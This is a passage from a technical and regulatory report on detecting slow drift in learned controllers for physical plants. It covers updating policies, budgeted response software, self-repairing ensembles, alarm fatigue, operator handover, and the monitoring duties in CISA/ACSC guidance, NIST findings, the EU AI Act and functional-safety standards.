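Good records make these decisions easier to reverse. *Physical AI* recommends logging what the system observed, the action it intended, the measured response, the hardware and software versions, any human intervention and the verified outcome. A revised model needs fresh physical trials under the conditions in which the old model failed, on tasks the old model handled well and across normal variation. The trial data should be separate from the data engineers used to develop the revision. In a plant, a full test could take months, because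 a model that fixes a problem in August may do worse in January.

### Frozen, scheduled and continuous learning

The table applies three updating policies to the numerical example, in which the plant drifts by 0.02 points a day. It assumes that each updated model predicts the average of its training data.

| Updating policy | Mean residual after the first months | Evidence of drift in the residual |
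|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Keeps growing, 7.3 points after a year | All of it |
| Retrained every 90 days on the last 90 days | Rises from 0.9 to 2.7 points, then resets | Only what builds up between updates |
| Retrained daily on the last 60 days | Stays at about 0.6 points | Very little |

The frozen model gives the clearest evidence of drift but the worst predictions, which is why the earlier advice was to keep a frozen copy for monitoring and use an updated model to control the plant.

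The forecaster in the hotel system updates every five minutes, so bad readings are a particular concern. Ali and colleagues limit how much any one reading can change the model. After three isolated spikes of 3.3 to 5.1°C in the data, the forecasts settled within one to nine cycles. However, a thermometer that drifted by 0.01°C a day would probably pass every check, and the forecaster would learn the thermometer's error. An operator therefore cannot conclude from the forecaster's steady accuracy that the sensors and equipment have stayed the same.

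When a model updates daily, the operator can still recover some of the evidence of drift by running a fixed set of old inputs through each new version. If the January model predicts 460 kW for a stored set of summer days and the December model predicts 494 kW for the same days, the increase suggests that the plant now uses about 7 per cent more energy under the same conditions. The predictions may also change because the model has more data, so engineers should confirm the result with a physical check such as an energy balance.

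Limits on updates also need a fixed reference. If a controller's typical command moved half a point in the same direction every night, it would move 15 points in a month, even though each step looked harmless. The hotel team avoids this in its shadow trial by measuring how far each new version is from the original controller.

### Choosing a response on a budget

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) present software that chooses among responses with different costs. It can do nothing, recalibrate the model's confidence scores, adapt the model slightly, request true outcomes, retrain, return to an earlier version, or pass difficult cases to a fallback such as human review. Retraining costs 12 units, returning to an earlier version 1.5, and passing cases to a fallback 0.3. The software also enforces a waiting period between expensive actions.

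It first estimates from the inputs, the model's confidence and any delayed outcomes which type of drift is likely. It then requests true outcomes for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + margin for uncertainty.

The margin is wide enough that the bound holds with 95 per cent confidence no matter how often the software checks it. While the bound is at or below 20 per cent, the software selects from the minor actions. If the bound rises above 20 per cent, the software passes cases to the fallback and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

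The researchers compared this method with simpler ones on streams of images. One stream combined a sudden change in image quality, a gradual change in what the labels meant (a form of concept drift) and a change affecting a small group of images:

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 2.6 | 52 | 185 |
| Constant adaptation | 52.0 | 4 | 66 |
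| Scheduled retraining | 36.0 | 10 | 92 |
| Chosen responses, without the error bound | 16.8 | 8 | 84 |
| Chosen responses, with the error bound | 21.2 | 0 | 58 |

Constant adaptation cost more than twice as much as the full method and still allowed four violations. However, the figures combine all three kinds of change, so they do not show how well the method handles gradual drift alone.

The method is harder to use in a plant. An image classifier can decline to answer, but a cooling plant always needs a command, so handing control to the fallback means accepting lower efficiency while it runs. Returning to an earlier model helps after a bad update but not after fouling, because the earlier model is even more out of date.

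Collecting enough outcomes could also take too long. If 10 per cent of sampled cases are errors, about 150 independent outcomes are needed to keep a standard upper bound on the error rate below 20 per cent for a single check, and more are needed if the bound must allow repeated checks. A plant with one independent outcome a day would take five months to collect 150, while slow drift continued.

### Controllers that repair themselves

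*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller designed to remove the need for an operator's decision. It is a group of neural networks, each of which receives data from a different random selection of the sensors. If each of ten networks has an even chance of receiving data from a given sensor, a fault in that sensor leaves about five of them unaffected. The controller combines the networks' proposed actions, giving more weight to confident networks, and after every step trains all of them towards the combined action.

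A simulated four-legged walker could no longer move after a shift in the reading of one joint angle. With continued learning, groups whose networks received 50 or 70 per cent of the sensor readings recovered close to their original performance over 100 episodes, but a group whose networks received all the readings did not recover. After a complete sensor failure, recovery was only partial.

The test closest to drift used a simulated two-legged runner and steadily increased the noise in two of its readings. The runner travelled significantly farther before it collapsed when its controller kept learning than when the same controller did not. Continued learning delayed the failure, which could give an operator time to step in, but did not prevent it.

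The paper reports no tests of the method on hardware. The method seems better suited to faulty sensors than to worn equipment. Every network was trained with a clean valve, so when the valve fouls, their combined action can also be wrong, and training towards it would reinforce the error. Even if retraining succeeds, a broken sensor could remain in service unless the system also reports the fault.

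### Too many alarms

Suppose a site monitors 200 signals, and each gives one false alarm a year on average. Staff then receive about four false alarms a week. If the tests also catch the site's two real cases of drift each year, 200 of the 202 alarms are false. At two hours per investigation, the false alarms take 400 hours a year, or ten working weeks.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding carefully after many false alarms. A technician who has found nothing wrong 99 times in 100 is likely to give the next alarm only a quick look, even if it is real. Setting each test to produce one false alarm every ten years would reduce the total to 20 a year. For the CUSUM test in the numerical example, this would delay detection by only about three weeks.

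False alarms also tend to arrive together, because one hot spell can affect dozens of signals. Grouping alarms by machine would give staff one case to investigate instead of thirty. Listing the machines with the least remaining capacity first would help staff use their time well.

### Handing a degraded plant to an operator

Operators lose practice when a learned controller runs the plant most of the time. If it is off for only five days a year and four people share the shifts, each of them runs the plant without it for only about 30 hours a year. Using the old rules on one day in ten, as in the trial design described earlier, would raise this to about 220 hours. It would also regularly test whether the fallback still works on the plant in its current condition. If the fallback is automatic, though, staff mostly gain practice in supervising it and may need separate exercises in manual control.

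An automatic switch is most likely to hand control to the operator when the plant is under strain. In the valve example with a load of 85 units, the operator might take over with the room at 25.2°C and the valve already fully open. The room would reach its limit of 27°C in 72 minutes. An operator who still thought the valve could deliver 100 units would expect the room to cool and might spend much of that time waiting, a mistake similar to the one at Texas City.

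Gamble and Gao's 2018 system let operators leave AI control at any time and smoothed the transfer, which prevents sudden changes in the equipment. Operators also need to know how much capacity is left, which sensors may be wrong and how soon the plant could reach a limit. A planned handover on a mild day, soon after the first credible drift alarm, would let staff learn how the degraded plant behaves while they still have time to correct a mistake.

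## What do regulators and standards require?

From December 2027, operators in the European Union will have a legal duty to monitor certain learned controllers, mainly those whose failure could endanger people. The duty will mostly not cover controllers that only save energy. Government advice from the US and its allies covers far more systems but is voluntary. Neither the law nor the advice specifies how quickly to detect drift, how many false alarms to accept or which reference period to use.

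### Advice from the cyber-security agencies

In December 2025, CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Their partners included agencies from five other countries. The agencies list drift as one of ten risks and warn that it can reduce safety, productivity and availability. They say in a disclaimer that all the recommendations are voluntary.

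The agencies advise owners to log the inputs and outputs of each AI component under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines. An engineer could later compute residuals from this log if it also contains the measured outcomes. Owners should also use the "known good state" mentioned earlier to decide when to carry out maintenance or restore a backup.

The agencies recommend that owners set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the system's performance falls too low, but they do not suggest values. For AI that actively changes control logic, they recommend that safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state trigger human intervention, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so approving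 each one would bring back the manual work that Google's operators complained about before 2018.

Two other recommendations could make slow drift harder to find. The agencies advise owners to update models continuously with new data, which can hide the drift unless someone keeps a frozen copy for comparison. They also expect software safety thresholds to shift from setpoints towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Unlike a fixed limit of 45°F, an anomaly detector that keeps learning may come to treat changes in the plant as normal.

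### Would their monitoring example catch slow drift?

The predictive-maintenance model in the agencies' example can read plant data but cannot send commands. The control chart that accompanies its dashboards tracks predicted downtime instead of prediction errors, so it can miss drift altogether.

Suppose the model predicts an average of 20 hours of downtime a month, with a standard deviation of 4 hours. Over a year, a change that no sensor measures gradually raises the true average to 30 hours. The predictions still average 20, so a chart of them with limits at 8 and 32 hours shows no change, while the average error grows to 10 hours.

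Charting the errors would help, but looking for outliers would still be slow. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 4 hours, the upper limit is 12 hours, and the probability that the chart has raised an alarm does not reach 50% until the eleventh month. CUSUM, another form of statistical process control, would respond sooner. An operator could therefore follow the guidance and still choose a method that never finds slow drift.

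### What NIST found about monitoring

The 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues records problems with monitoring but sets no requirements. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held workshops with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme and combined them with excerpts from the literature.

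The six categories of monitoring are functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Drift comes under functionality, which covers whether a system keeps working as intended. One participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale, and another asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring. The second question applies directly to a plant, where each retraining or repair can reset the residual.

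Rao and colleagues treat the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable outcomes to check predictions against, as a separate barrier. They cite a call for monitoring methods that need fewer confirmed outcomes. Missing ground truth is a bigger problem for generative AI, their report's main subject, and for water-treatment works than for chillers with power meters.

The report also leaves open how often to monitor, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Monitoring frequency may make little difference for slow drift. In the earlier numerical example, a monthly check against a fixed level found the drift after about 120 days, compared with about 110 days for a daily CUSUM.

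### Which controllers does the EU AI Act cover?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller for one of these services is therefore classed as high-risk under this listing only if it is a safety component.

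The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended that definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

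On a plain reading, the definition would sort some typical controllers as follows:

| Learned controller | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses chiller setpoints in an office to save energy | Not high-risk | Annex III does not list office cooling, and the purpose is optimisation |
| Schedules a waterworks' pumps to save electricity, with separate pressure protection | Probably not high-risk | The separate protection should prevent harm if the schedule is poor |
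| Sets the chlorine dose for drinking water | Probably high-risk | A wrong dose could endanger health |
| Shuts a gas line when the pressure is abnormal | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent harm |

The chlorine controller is the hardest to classify. A recital in the 2024 Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as parts that the infrastructure can function without, such as fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. That description seems to exclude a plant's main process controller. But the 2026 article includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and an article carries more legal weight than a recital.

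The definition gives companies a reason to put safety limits in a separate, verified layer, since a failure of the learned part is then less likely to endanger anyone. This is good engineering, but it may also take the learned part outside the Act and so remove any legal duty to check whether its model has drifted.

### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. An operator that builds a controller for its own plant would normally be both.

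Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The purpose of this post-market monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Detecting drift fits that purpose, although the definition does not mention it. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and its instructions to state its accuracy. The stated accuracy could serve as a fixed baseline, but the provider chooses the accuracy measure.

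Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The quality of their monitoring therefore depends heavily on the instructions. If the instructions recommended comparing each month with the one before, a deployer in the earlier example could follow them and still miss the drift for three years.

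High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An operator that deletes older logs can compare current performance only with the past six months. In the earlier example, the first and last 30 days of a six-month log would differ by only about 3 points, and they fall in nearly opposite seasons. Keeping the logs for several years would cost little and solve both problems.

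Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days in general, and within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they do not limit how long drift may go unnoticed beforehand. Wasted energy alone would not normally count as a serious incident.

Drift does not by itself trigger a new assessment under the EU AI Act. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", which must be a change to the AI system, so a change to the plant, such as a fouled heat exchanger, does not qualify. Retraining does change the system, but the definition excludes changes that the provider planned for in the initial assessment.

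### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It left the articles on logging, deployers' duties and incident deadlines unchanged, but postponed the high-risk rules:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a template |
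| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for Annex III systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in products that already need third-party safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

The original Act called for a binding template. The European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance, so even if the Commission recommends a detection delay, providers will not strictly have to adopt it. The guidance may arrive only three months before the first duties begin, which would leave a provider that waits for it too little time to collect reference data from all four seasons.

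Except for those meant for public authorities, systems already in service when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private operator could therefore keep running an old, frozen model without any of these duties. Such a model is more likely to be out of date than a new one, and the exemption gives the operator a reason not to redesign it.

### Sector rules and functional safety

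The amendment removes industrial machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add corresponding ones to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements must reflect the Act's articles on logs, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. The amendment itself sets no detection delay, false-alarm rate or reference period for machinery.

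Some electricity and water rules limit outcomes, regardless of the type of controller. The North American grid standard BAL-001-2 allows the imbalance between a region's supply and demand to exceed its limit for no more than 30 consecutive minutes. US drinking-water rules have long required conventional filtration plants to keep turbidity (cloudiness) at or below 0.3 units in at least 95 per cent of each month's readings. The time periods in these rules don't measure how long a model has been wrong. A filtration controller could meet the turbidity limit for months by adding more and more chemical, just as the fouled valve in the earlier example kept the room cool by opening further.

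Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a shutdown system closing a valve. The main international standard, IEC 61508, sets numerical limits on dangerous failures. In its 2010 edition, a continuously operating safety function at the lowest of four safety levels must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure (by the rule of three), or about 34 years, which is impossible for a learned controller that changes every few months.

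For certain systems without a backup, the standard also gives credit for automatic self-tests only if the test and the response together finish before the hazard can develop. This limits detection delay, but it was written for equipment faults. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, which provides information rather than requirements. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current international AI standards mostly address office-type IT systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure.

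### Should the rules contain numbers?

Plants differ too much for one detection requirement to suit them all. Suppose a regulator required every operator to detect the example's drift within 120 days, with no more than one false alarm in ten years. The example's plant could comply by using CUSUM. A plant with twice the noise could not, through no fault of its staff, because it would have to accept more false alarms to detect the drift in time.

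A fixed number can also become a target that staff meet only on paper, as may have happened with the action items at Texas City. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this concern about monitoring in general, and Rao and colleagues list monitoring's dependence on the particular use as a barrier to standard methods. Leaving the choice to operators has precedent even in a strictly regulated industry. The maintenance rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1991 required nuclear plants to monitor equipment against goals they set themselves.

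An operator who can choose any alarm threshold can set one that is almost never crossed. An inspector would struggle to object, because "appropriate" monitoring has no agreed meaning. Vendors who sell a controller on its energy savings also have little reason to recommend a test that might show those savings disappearing. One NIST participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

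A regulator could instead prescribe how to calculate the permitted delay. Suppose fouling lowers the gain of the cooling valve by 0.001 a day. A plant with a peak load of 85 units loses the capacity to meet it after 150 days. If a cleaning takes 30 days to arrange, the alarm has to come within 120 days after fouling starts. A plant with a peak load of 70 units would have 270 days. The calculation needs an estimate of how fast the valve fouls, but it ties the permitted delay to the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

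IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industries, already requires companies to specify a response time and a maximum rate of false trips for each safety function, but lets them choose the values. The Commission's template could similarly require providers to state the smallest drift they intend to detect, the expected detection delay, the interval between false alarms and the reference period. An inspector could then use the plant's own logs to run the artificial-drift test described earlier and check the provider's claims.
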